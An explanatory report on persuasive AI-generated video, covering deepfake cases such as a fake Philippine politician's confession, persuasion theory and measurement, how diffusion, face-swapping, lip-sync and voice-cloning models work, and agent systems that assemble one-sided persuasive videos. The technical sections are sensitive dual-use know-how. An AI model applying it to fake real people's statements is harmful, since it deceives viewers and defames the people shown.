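# Persuasive AI-generated video: how it is made, how it influences viewers, and how manipulation is countered

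## What is persuasive AI-generated video?

Persuasive AI-generated video is video made wholly or largely with artificial intelligence (AI) to change what viewers believe, feel or do. It includes product advertisements, campaign spots, health messages, computer-generated presenters (avatars) and fake recordings of real people. The same software can be used honestly or dishonestly, as two cases from 2025 and 2026 show.

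In November 2025 Coca-Cola released two AI-made remakes of its 1995 Christmas advertisement "The Holidays Are Coming". It disclosed the use of AI in the headline of its announcement, *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season* (2025), which also named the two studios that did the work. According to The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI*, the company's marketing chief said production took about a month instead of a year. The software generated more than 70,000 clips, which artists then refined. The advertisements drew a backlash, and for Christmas 2026 the company switched to spots about family and friends, as Kelly reported in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026).

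In March 2026 Facebook users in the Philippines shared a video in which Mica Gonzales, a member of the country's House of Representatives, seemed to admit taking a suitcase of cash as a kickback from public building projects. She had not said this. Someone had fed an unrelated video into an AI tool, according to MindaNews' *Viral video of Rep. Gonzales addressing ‘suitcase’ issue is AI-generated* (2026). VERA Files' *‘Maleta’ confession video of Pampanga solon AI-GENERATED* (2026) traced the original to October 2025 and found that it was about a medical mission. Investigators were then looking into claims that former marines had delivered suitcases of cash to top officials, so the fake confession fitted a story already in the news. Thai PBS's *Natthaphong’s viral admission of vote buying* similarly traced a Thai party leader's fake admission to a genuine broadcast about a candidate's arrest.

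The Coca-Cola advertisement and the Gonzales confession both rework older, real material, and both try to persuade viewers, one to like a brand and the other to condemn a politician. The advertisement can persuade viewers who don't believe that the trucks really drove through that snow, but the confession is, in principle, a reason to condemn Gonzales only for viewers who believe it is a real recording. However, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that most participants continued to rely on a fake confession even after a warning.

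### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The communication scholar Richard Perloff defines persuasion as using words, images or other symbols to get people to think or act differently about an issue "in an atmosphere of free choice". The survey *AI-Empowered Persuasive Video Generation* (Liu and Yu, 2021) uses this definition. *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader one that includes any attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviour. Under the broader definition, the fake confession and the Christmas advertisement are both persuasion. Perloff's condition of free choice distinguishes them, because a person who makes a decision based on invented evidence is free only in a limited sense.

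In this report, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, unlike persuasion they could recognise and weigh. Deception means deliberately leading someone to believe something false. A video can manipulate without deceiving. For example, a loan advertisement might contain nothing untrue and still rush viewers into signing before they have read the terms. The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry. Almost every advertisement uses music and good-looking people, and the word "manipulation" would be useless if it covered all of that. A fair test is whether viewers could notice how the music affects them and discount it, and the answer will be different for children than for adults.

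*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disinformation, which people spread knowing it to be false, from misinformation, which they spread by mistake. Deception requires intent, so whoever made the Gonzales video deceived people, but a cousin who shared it in good faith did not. The sharer's intent doesn't change the harm to the next viewer.

Synthetic video is video with images, sound or both that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that appears to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The name comes from deep learning, the kind of AI used to make deepfakes, and Ching and colleagues date the first recorded incident to 2017. Coca-Cola's advertisement and the Gonzales confession are both synthetic video, but only the confession is a deepfake.

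Neither term indicates whether a video is honest. Film-makers use deepfake techniques to create scenes with dead actors, and educators use them to present information in several languages, as Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out. Museums have recreated historical figures who talk to visitors. The vodka brand Svedka made its use of AI part of the pitch in a 2026 Super Bowl ad, a mostly AI-generated spot with dancing robots. Its marketing chief, quoted in Semafor's *AI-generated ads hit the Super Bowl* (2026), said the aim was to start a conversation rather than to save money.

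Authentic footage can also mislead, as when someone puts today's date on a real film of last year's flood. Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor as an invented local official admitting to a bribe, and also made a face-swapped version from the same script. Viewers who had no warning rated the official almost equally guilty in both. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the average was 2.18 for the unedited film and 2.14 for the deepfake. People also mislead each other by calling real footage fake. Ching and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts about Russia's war in Ukraine in which this was the most frequent kind of misinformation related to deepfakes.

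Some videos are hard to classify as honest or deceptive. In 2025 a TikTok account posted a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, talking about speeding up an existing policy on zero-emission cars. The original post was tagged as AI-generated, but it came out around the election of a new leader, when Canadians expected to hear about policy changes. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) argues that this timing made the clip more likely to mislead.

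### The Elaboration Likelihood Model

Much of the research on persuasive video draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM), which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. When people are likely to do that, they weigh the arguments (the central route to persuasion). Otherwise they rely on surface cues such as an expert's title, a likeable face or a pleasant mood (the peripheral route).

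In the classic test, reported in Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), 160 students were given a booklet of magazine advertisements, including one for an invented razor called Edge. Half expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon reach their city (high involvement). The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was being test-marketed only on the East Coast (low involvement). Some students saw strong arguments, such as that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and others saw weak ones, such as that it floats. The endorsers were either famous athletes or ordinary residents of Bakersfield, California. Each student then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

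| Involvement and endorser | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low, ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low, famous athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High, ordinary citizens | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High, famous athletes | −1.36 | 1.80 |

For students with a razor to choose, strong arguments raised the average rating by about 3.1 points and the athletes made no reliable difference. For students with no razor at stake, the athletes raised it by about 1.1 points and strong arguments by about 0.9. Since arguments still influenced people who had little reason to care, it is better to think of viewers as using both routes to different degrees than as using only one.

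The theory also predicts that attitudes formed through the central route last longer and guide behaviour better. The razor experiment gives weaker evidence for this. Attitude and intention to buy correlated at 0.59 among the involved students and 0.36 among the rest. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the experiment did not track whether anyone bought the razor.

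Applying the ELM to video is difficult because the same image can be a cue or an argument. In an earlier experiment with shampoo, Petty and Cacioppo found that attractive endorsers persuaded involved and uninvolved viewers equally well. They later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) questioned the division into two routes altogether. The ELM is still useful for sorting what is in a video, provided the sorting allows that pictures can be central and words peripheral.

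### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

The ELM largely leaves out what viewers think of the persuader. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In their model, persuasion is an interaction between two parties who each have goals. Liu and Yu list three kinds of knowledge that the parties bring: knowledge of the topic, of how persuasion works, and of each other. Someone buying a used car may know little about engines but still recognize "another buyer is coming at four" as a sales tactic.

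Friestad and Wright use the word "cope" for how people respond to attempts to influence them, which covers more than resistance. For example, a viewer who needs a razor can recognise an advertisement as an attempt to influence them and still buy the razor. Most discussions of advertising and labels rely on a simplified version of this idea, in which viewers resist once they recognise such an attempt.

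The model suggests why the confession is a more dangerous format than the advertisement in the two opening examples. Viewers who see a Coca-Cola logo know at once that somebody is selling something. The Gonzales video looked like a politician's statement and showed no seller, so viewers had no obvious reason to be wary. The model also suggests a problem with labels. A "Made with AI" label describes how a video was made, but not who wants what from the viewer, and people can recognise AI without recognising persuasion. The backlash against Coca-Cola's advertisements may well have had more to do with the AI than with the selling.

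### How researchers measure persuasion

To test whether a video persuades, experimenters randomly assign people to watch it (the treated group) or not (the control group). They don't let people choose, because those who choose to watch a party's video often agree with the party already. With random assignment and enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the video probably caused any later difference between them. After the treated group has watched, both groups mark their position on an attitude scale, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and the difference between the groups' averages is the attitude shift. Some studies instead compare each person's answers before and after the video, which is cheaper but riskier, because answers can change for other reasons.

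Suppose treated viewers average 54 on the 100-point scale and controls average 51. The effect is 3 points. To compare it with results from other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If that is 25 points, the effect size (often called Cohen's *d*) is

(54 − 51) / 25 = 0.12 standard deviations.

This effect is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated viewer would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With 100 people per group, chance alone would often produce a 3-point gap, and a study would need roughly 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The effect size also depends on how much the audience's views vary. Among people who mostly agree with each other, with a standard deviation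 of 10, the same 3 points would be an effect size of 0.3.

What the control group sees matters as much as its size. Clark and Lewandowsky showed theirs the same scene of the official in a bar, but with the noise of a slot machine covering the confession. With this kind of control, researchers can test whether the message had an effect, but to test whether video was needed to deliver it, they need another group that gets the same message as text or sound. Ching and colleagues found 22 studies of deepfakes' effects on viewers and complained that many had no such comparison. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with homemade political deepfakes, included both text and synthetic audio for comparison.

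Persuasion can change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that Gonzales took the money. An attitude is an evaluation, such as how favourably a voter regards her. Behaviour is what the voter does in the polling booth, and because experimenters can rarely observe that, they tend to ask about intentions instead. One of these can change without the others, so a study that finds changed beliefs has not shown that votes changed. In the razor experiment, the famous athletes improved uninvolved students' attitudes but did not change their intention to buy.

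### Origins in e-commerce

Research on making persuasive video automatically began in e-commerce. Online marketplaces had found that video helped sell products, but individual sellers and very small firms could not afford a professional production team. In 2019 Liu and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, built a system that selected from a seller's existing photos and clips and put them in a persuasive order. Testers rated its videos 9.9% more persuasive than those made by the best earlier method. Such ratings measure how persuasive a video seems. They are easier to collect than measurements of attitude change, but are weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind.

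Later work moved from promoting products to promoting opinions. *CogenPVG* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as the first for general topics outside commerce. It defines persuasive video generation as a mapping, (*t*, *s*) → *V*, in which the user supplies a topic *t* and a target stance *s*, and the software returns a video *V* meant to lead the audience to favour that stance. The paper tests the system on 36 topics, for and against each, and measures both attitude shift and perceived persuasiveness. The system looks up evidence and checks its own arguments, but the definition does not require the stance to be true. The user needs no footage, because the software generates the pictures, voice and music.

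## How do AI models make realistic video, faces and voices?

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video by removing the noise in steps. A user describes a scene or supplies a picture, and the software returns a clip of up to 30 seconds, usually with sound. Older techniques change only one part of a real recording, such as the face, the mouth or the voice. The two approaches increasingly overlap, because the newest generators also accept photographs, footage and voice samples.

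Companies rarely publish full details of their best models. *Wan* (2025) is an exception. It is Alibaba's technical report on a generator whose code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The generator has three main parts: an autoencoder that compresses the video, a text encoder that turns the user's prompt into numbers, and a transformer that removes the noise.

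### Compressing the video

Five seconds of 1280 × 720 video at 24 frames a second is 120 frames. Each pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue, so the clip contains

120 × 1280 × 720 × 3 ≈ 332 million values.

Processing that many values dozens of times would be too expensive, so the model works on a compressed version called a latent. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that shrinks the video and a decoder that rebuilds it. Developers train the pair together to make the rebuilt video as close as possible to the original. Wan's encoder reduces the number of frames by a factor of 4 and the height and width by a factor of 8 each. At every remaining position it stores 16 values instead of 3, so the latent contains

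30 × 160 × 90 × 16 ≈ 6.9 million values,

which is 48 times fewer. (Wan compresses the first frame on its own so that it can also handle still images. That would add one latent frame, which this calculation leaves out.)

The model then cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 by 2 positions. Each patch becomes a token, the unit that a transformer works with, and the clip has

30 × 80 × 45 = 108,000 tokens.

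One token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

In a transformer, the kind of network also used in chatbots, tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In Wan, every token takes in information from every other token in the clip, which helps a face look the same in the fifth second as in the first. This requires a lot of computation, because 108,000 tokens form about 11.7 billion pairs, and doubling the clip's length quadruples the number of pairs. With the same compression, a 30-second clip would have 648,000 tokens and 36 times as many pairs. At a million tokens, attention can take up to 95% of the training time, according to *Wan*. The amount of computation helps explain why generators still produce clips that last seconds rather than minutes.

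Compression also loses detail. The decoder has to fill in whatever the encoder discarded, and small lettering and distant faces tend to suffer first.

### Removing the noise

To train the transformer, developers take the latent of a real video, *x*₀, and random noise of the same size, *e*. They pick a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *e*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean video, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption *c*, and has to predict *e* − *x*₀, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

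loss = average of ‖*u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*e* − *x*₀)‖²

Here *u* is the network's prediction. This form of diffusion is called flow matching. Wan uses the same method but reverses the labels, so *x*₀ is the noise and the signs change.

To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and moves in the opposite direction to the prediction, a small step Δ at a time:

new *x* = *x*ₜ − Δ · *u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)

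Wan typically takes about 50 steps. When *t* reaches 0, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

A toy example shows why one big step isn't enough. Suppose the training "videos" are single numbers, half of them +1 and half −1. Pure noise contains no information about which of the two it should become, so the prediction with the smallest squared error points to their average, 0. Starting from a noise value of 0.5, one step ends at 0, which is unlike anything in the training data. Two steps end at 0.46, and four steps end almost exactly at 1. With real video, the average of everything that fits the prompt is a blur, and the steps gradually narrow it down to one scene.

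Developers can cut the number of steps by distillation, which means training a second network to produce in a few steps what the first produces in many. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), a report from TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes a generator that became more than ten times faster through distillation and more efficient computing.

The network learns what video with a given caption tends to look like. The training objective does not depend on whether the event took place, so a prompt for an invented flood works as well as a prompt for a real one.

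### Following the prompt

Wan's text encoder turns the prompt into 512 tokens, and each layer of the transformer uses cross-attention to pass information from these text tokens to the video tokens. This works only if the training videos have good captions. Descriptions from the web were too brief, so Wan's developers trained a separate model to write detailed ones and to recognise thousands of celebrities, landmarks and film characters. A caption that names a celebrity links the name to a face, which presumably helps the generator depict a famous person from a name alone.

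Even with good captions, a plain diffusion model often follows the prompt loosely. Most generators therefore use classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans described in 2022. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it (written ∅), and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided *u* = *u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, ∅) + *w* · [*u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − *u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, ∅)]

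If *w* is 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt, and if *w* is 5, the prompt's effect on the prediction is multiplied by five. For the prompt "a worried nurse", guidance amplifies everything that distinguishes worried nurses from video in general. The clip fits the description better, but clips from the same prompt become more alike, and colours can look unnaturally strong. Making two predictions per step also doubles the computation. Wan saves some of it by reusing results from earlier steps, which makes generation 1.62 times faster.

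Users' prompts usually contain much less detail than the captions, so a language model rewrites them first. In one of Wan's examples, a user asked for a camera following a motorboat that chases dolphins. The rewritten prompt added a documentary style, a driver in a life jacket with a focused and excited expression, and a bright blue sky. A persuader who types one line may therefore get a documentary look without thinking of it.

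### Selecting the training data

Wan's developers trained it on billions of images and videos. They filtered out blurred, overexposed and sexual material and pictures full of text, and the first round removed about half of the collection. They also removed AI-generated images, because even a share below 10% noticeably worsened the results. They used fewer interview-style videos too, because a model learns little about motion from people sitting and talking.

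After this general training, developers tune the model towards what people like. For Seedance 1.5 pro, ByteDance first trained the model on a smaller set of high-quality clips, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here, a second model learns to score clips as human raters would, and the generator learns to produce clips that score highly. ByteDance's scores covered motion, visual appeal and sound quality. This tuning is part of the reason generated video looks polished, whether it is an advertisement or a forged confession.

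### Generating sound with the picture

The simplest way to add speech to AI video is to generate a silent clip and add a voice afterwards, but by then the mouth movements are already fixed. Seedance 1.5 pro instead generates picture and sound together. Its transformer has one branch for each, and a joint module passes information between them. Because the model turns noise into both at the same time, the lip movements and the speech can influence each other. The same applies to a slamming door or a dancer's steps.

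*Seedance 1.5 pro* also lists failures in such systems. Sometimes a voice is heard while no mouth moves, or the speech seems to come from the wrong person. ByteDance tested the next version in *Seedance 2.0* (2026). On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for how well sound matched picture rose from 2.91 to 3.75. For Chinese conversations between several people, it rose from 2.36 to 3.86. ByteDance was scoring its own product, but it had less reason to favor one version over the other because it made both.

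### Swapping and animating faces

A forger or a dubbing studio can often start with real footage, which already has the setting, lighting and body language, and change only the face or the words.

The classic method of face swapping uses one encoder and two decoders. Suppose someone wants to put Ben's face on Anna's body. The encoder learns to compress pictures of both people, while one decoder learns to rebuild only Anna's face and the other only Ben's. Since the encoder has to serve both decoders, its compressed code mostly captures what varies in the same way for both faces, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the lighting. Each decoder adds the features of its own person. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of Anna and sends the code to Ben's decoder. That decoder produces Ben's face with Anna's expression, and the software blends it into the original frame.

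This method needs many pictures of both people and must be retrained for every pair. Later systems use a face-recognition network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the person's identity. A single network can then draw that identity onto any face, sometimes from one photograph. Both methods have trouble when a hand passes in front of the face or the head turns to the side. They also keep the original person's hair, build and voice, so a good swap usually starts with an actor who resembles the target. This problem was easier to avoid in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment because the invented official had no public face to match.

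Portrait animation starts from a still photograph instead. The network takes the person's appearance from the photograph and the movement from a "driving" video of somebody else. It estimates how each region of the face in the driving video moves, shifts the matching regions of the photograph the same way, and fills in what the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth or the far side of the head. Good systems transfer changes in position rather than the positions themselves, because copying the positions would give the portrait the shape of the other person's face. The result looks less like the person in the photograph as the head turns further, because the network has to generate more of the image.

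### Lip synchronisation, voice cloning and avatars

Lip synchronisation changes the mouth in an existing video to match new speech. In a common design, the software hides the lower half of the face in every frame, and a network fills it in using the new audio and other pictures of the same person. During training, a second network scores how well the mouth matches the sound, and the first is adjusted to raise that score. The eyes, hands and background stay unchanged. Film companies use the technique for dubbing, but it is equally suited to faking an admission by a politician.

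The new speech can come from an actor or a cloned voice. One approach to voice cloning uses a network that has learned to produce similar codes for recordings of the same speaker and different codes for different speakers. A text-to-speech model uses the code for the target speaker and the script to predict a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Another network then converts the spectrogram into sound.

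A newer approach compresses speech into tokens and trains a model to predict the next one, much as a chatbot does with text. Given a few seconds of someone's voice and a text to read, the model continues the recording in the same voice. It often copies the accent and the echo of the room too, which can make a fake phone call or speech in a hall sound more natural. In a related technique called voice conversion, an actor supplies the words, timing and emotion, and the software changes only the sound of the voice.

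Avatars combine these techniques. A company films a consenting presenter, or generates a face that belongs to nobody, and stores the appearance and a voice. Customers type a script, a speech model turns it into speech, and lip synchronisation or portrait animation moves the face. They can change a price in the script or translate the message without filming anyone again. Early avatars were easy to recognise because they moved little below the neck. Generators that produce the whole body, voice and scene together remove that limitation.

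### Generating video from references

Such generators can also do some of what face-swapping software does. In reference-based generation, the user supplies pictures, clips or recordings along with the text. The model converts these into tokens too, and uses them in the same way as the prompt when generating the video. A user can take a character from a photograph, a camera movement from a film clip and a voice from a recording.

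Seedance 2.0 accepted up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, accepts 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also edit a finished clip at a chosen moment or continue it for another 30 seconds with the same characters.

The results are still not exact copies. ByteDance's evaluators gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 3.31 out of 5 for how well it preserved a starting image, and gave Kling 3.0, from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Kuaishou, 3.18. A face that changes slightly from scene to scene is a bigger problem for someone faking a well-known politician than for an advertiser using an invented character, because viewers know the politician's real face.

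### The leading models in late 2026

AI-generated clips of 30 seconds, the length of a standard television commercial, became available in 2026. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, doubling its previous limit of 15 seconds. Kling 4.0 followed in October with the same length, stereo sound and lip synchronisation in several languages. Users can give it up to ten images to set how the picture should look at chosen points. It performed about as well as Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in benchmark comparisons, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026). Users can extend a Kling clip to two minutes, according to 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Longer videos have to be joined together from several clips, either by a person or by planning software.

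Google competes more on price. On 5 November it announced a model that makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less than its predecessor (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). The model costs about $0.07 per second at 720p, $0.10 at 1080p and $0.21 at 4K, according to TrustList's directory entry *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which draws on Google's price list. Users edit clips by describing changes in conversation.

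The research firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by showing voters two clips made from the same starting image and asking which they prefer, without telling them which model made which. The votes give each model an Elo score, a type of rating borrowed from chess in which only the differences between scores matter. The table shows a selection from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of late August 2026, before Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash came out. Seedance 2.5 was not yet listed. The prices are what developers charged for access through their own programming interfaces, converted from dollars per minute.

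| Model | Developer | Elo score | Price per second | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,191 | $0.15 | No |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1,184 | $0.13 | Yes |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,182 | $0.10 | No |
| grok-imagine-video-1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,111 | $0.14 | No |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | Alibaba | 1,106 | $0.17 | No |
| MAGI-2 Preview | Sand.ai | 1,100 | Not yet set | Yes |
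| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,084 | $0.40 | No |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | Kling | 1,072 | $0.34 | No |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | Lightricks | 1,043 | $0.13 | Yes |

The top three are practically tied, since a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Seedance 2.0 would beat Veo 3.1 about 65% of the time, at less than half the price. It would win about 75% of comparisons with Seedance 1.5 pro, which scored 1,000 and which ByteDance had released only in December 2025.

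Leads in this market do not last long. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 was 79 points ahead of every rival on Arena, another blind-vote site, for making video from text. Soon afterwards, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* put Seedance's lead over Alibaba's new HappyHorse-1.0 at 16 points, though both models' scores were still preliminary.

All these votes measure which clip people prefer, not which one they would believe is real. A glossy, dramatic clip may win a vote even if it looks less like real news footage than a dull one.

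Open-weight models changed the most. On the August list, the best open-weight model released before July, LTX-2.3 Fast, scored 955, more than 200 points below the leader. MiniMax H3, released in July, closed almost the whole gap. In a later edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which uses votes from private evaluators, H3 scored 1,356 for video without sound, and the leader, Gemini Omni Flash, scored 1,368. However, a good open model may have a closed successor. Alibaba published the weights of its early Wan models, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list Wan 2.6 or 2.7 as open.

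A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse prompts, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and users can also switch off a built-in watermark. Many home computers have the roughly 8 gigabytes of graphics memory that the smaller of Alibaba's two Wan models needed in 2025, although the newest open models may need far more.

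OpenAI, whose Sora had made AI video famous in 2024, left the market. It released Sora 2 in September 2025, but the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI dropped it while cutting "side projects" that used a lot of computing power, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Sora 2 may also have trailed its competitors in quality. In June, Sora 2 Pro was still listed in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, where it ranked 13th and was the most expensive model at $0.50 per second.

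In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head of research, Bill Peebles. 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the two sides had not agreed terms and that it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. The plan would be a partial reversal at most, since it would not bring back the consumer app.

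### What a usable clip costs

At $0.07 per second, 30 seconds of video cost $2.10. If each of the 70,000 clips behind Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisements had lasted five seconds, generating them all at this rate would have cost about $24,500. For a large company, then, the main expense is paying the people who choose and refine the clips.

A usable clip costs more than the list price because many attempts fail. In ByteDance's tests of video made from text, 51% of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the prompt, compared with 21% for Kling 3.0. To get one clip that meets that standard, a user would need about two attempts with Seedance and about five with Kling. The true difference may be smaller, since ByteDance makes Seedance and designed the test, but voters in blind comparisons also preferred Seedance 2.0 to Kling 3.0.

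### Faults that remain

Current models still make mistakes that a careful viewer can notice. *Seedance 2.0* lists slightly deformed objects, implausible motion in unusual situations, flickering fine detail, distorted sound, and wrong lip movements when several people speak. It also reports difficulty keeping several characters consistent and reproducing written text. Slow motion can hide some weaknesses. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, several leading generators produced it because it looks more stable, at the expense of lively movement.

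Developers are reducing these faults quickly. Between Seedance 1.5 and 2.0, the score for following instructions about on-screen text rose from 2.15 to 3.31, and that for the motion of objects that collide or react to force rose from 1.69 to 3.46. ByteDance Seed reports that version 2.5 improves skin, eyes, lighting and colour to reduce the artificial look common in AI video.

The faults are also worse in some kinds of video than in others. Seedance 2.0 scored 4.17 for matching sound to picture in English and 4.00 for the movement of faces showing emotion, but only 3.29 for the coordinated motion of groups and 2.86 for matching an off-screen voice to the picture. A fake confession or a sales pitch usually needs one person talking to a camera, which is close to what the model does best. A convincing fake of a riot, with dozens of people pushing and shouting at once, is considerably harder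 to make.

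## How is a whole persuasive video planned and assembled by software?

Besides generated clips, a persuasive video needs an argument, a sequence of shots, a script, music and captions. Current systems leave all of this to agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call other programs, such as a search engine or an image generator. An agent can turn one sentence into a finished video.

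### Arranging a seller's pictures

Liu and Yu's survey, written in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, divides the early e-commerce approach into three steps. The software first analyses the seller's images and clips, then selects and orders some of them, and finally adds music, movement and effects.

First, neural networks trained on people's responses predict how viewers will react to each picture, scoring it for emotion, aesthetics and memorability. One aesthetics dataset came from a photography contest website and had about 210 ratings per picture. To measure memorability, researchers showed people a stream of images and asked them to press a button whenever one repeated. For emotion, some researchers asked people directly, and others inferred the feeling from the words around a picture. The second method is cheaper but less accurate, since people don't always write what they feel.

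Ordering the pictures is a search problem. A seller with 20 photos could fill a ten-photo video in about 670 billion ways, so the software needs a score to maximise and a way to find a good sequence without trying them all. Alibaba's 2019 system scored sequences on how much neighbouring pictures differed (as a measure of information), how attractive the pictures were, and how much excitement they caused. It combined these using a Wundt curve, a hump-shaped curve from psychology in which more stimulation makes a video more persuasive up to a point, then puts viewers off. The system learned the curve's shape from data, then searched for the highest-scoring sequence that fitted the time limit. A later version added rules from film-making, such as starting with a wide shot and moving in to close-ups.

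These systems could put pictures in order but couldn't build a persuasive argument from them. Two photos of a kettle, for example, can look very different without giving anyone a reason to buy it. The third step was risky in a different way, because a network that animates a photo of a new product may have to fill in parts the photo doesn't show, possibly incorrectly. Liu and Yu also noted that nobody could measure a video's persuasiveness without human viewers.

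### From a topic and a stance to a video

CogenPVG, the system for general topics by Xiao and colleagues, works in four stages: argument reasoning, storyboard planning, asset creation and post-editing. At each stage, a critic agent scores a generator agent's output from 1 to 10 and suggests changes, which the generator then makes. The critics' criteria come from psychology. In the first stage, the critic judges the quality of the argument, which Xiao and colleagues assign to the central route of the Elaboration Likelihood Model. In the other three, the critics judge ease of understanding and emotion, which the paper assigns to the peripheral route.

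In one of the paper's examples, the topic is "Buy a used car" and the stance is "supporting". In the argument stage, the generator proposes about three viewpoints, which can include the drawbacks of the opposite choice. One viewpoint might be that a new car loses much of its value in the first few years. The critic checks whether the viewpoints are relevant, important and deep enough. The generator then runs three web searches for each viewpoint, picks out exact figures and the names of authoritative institutions, and writes the reasoning that connects this evidence to the conclusion. The critic looks for weak evidence and logical fallacies.

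In the storyboard stage, the generator groups the arguments into chapters and gives each one an emotion and a description of the music. A chapter about falling prices might be anxious, and one about the money saved might be cheerful. Each chapter contains one or more shots, each with a stated purpose, a scene, a camera movement and lines for the narrator. The critic flags jargon and anything that doesn't serve the purpose.

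The asset stage starts with a still picture for each shot. The generator makes several candidates and keeps the one with the fewest faults. If the critic's feedback is that the price tag should stand out more, an image editor changes the picture, which is quicker than starting again. A video model (Seedance 1.5 pro in the paper's tests) then animates the picture, while other models produce voice and music to match the chapter's emotion.

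Finally, the editing stage adds about four words of on-screen text next to the most important object. It splits the narration into captions of at most eight words, with numbers and emotive words in a different colour, and joins everything together.

The system also made a video against buying a used car, with its own evidence and chapters. Xiao and colleagues present this as flexibility. But because the software collects evidence for a conclusion the user has already chosen, each video argues for only one side, even if every fact in it is true. The researchers acknowledge that the system places no additional restrictions on what users enter and could help malicious users.

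### How well the videos persuaded people

Xiao and colleagues used CogenPVG and five alternatives to make videos for 72 persuasion goals, one for and one against each of 36 topics. Thirty-six raters rated their attitudes from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and also chose the more persuasive video from pairs.

| System | How it works | Average attitude shift | CogenPVG won / tied / lost |
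|---|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | Four stages with critics | 0.604 | – |
| AutoPVG | One agent does all four stages | 0.444 | 49% / 29% / 22% |
| DirectPVG | No argument stage and no critics | 0.347 | 54% / 26% / 20% |
| VideoGen | Commercial service using stock footage | 0.257 | 69% / 12% / 19% |
| MM-StoryAgent | Agents that make narrated stories | 0.243 | 64% / 14% / 22% |
| Anim-Director | Agent that makes animated stories | 0.127 | 79% / 12% / 9% |

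The raters gave 864 attitude answers, or 144 per system. An average shift of 0.604 is sizeable for one short video. It is equivalent to 87 of the 144 answers moving one step towards the video's stance while the rest stay the same.

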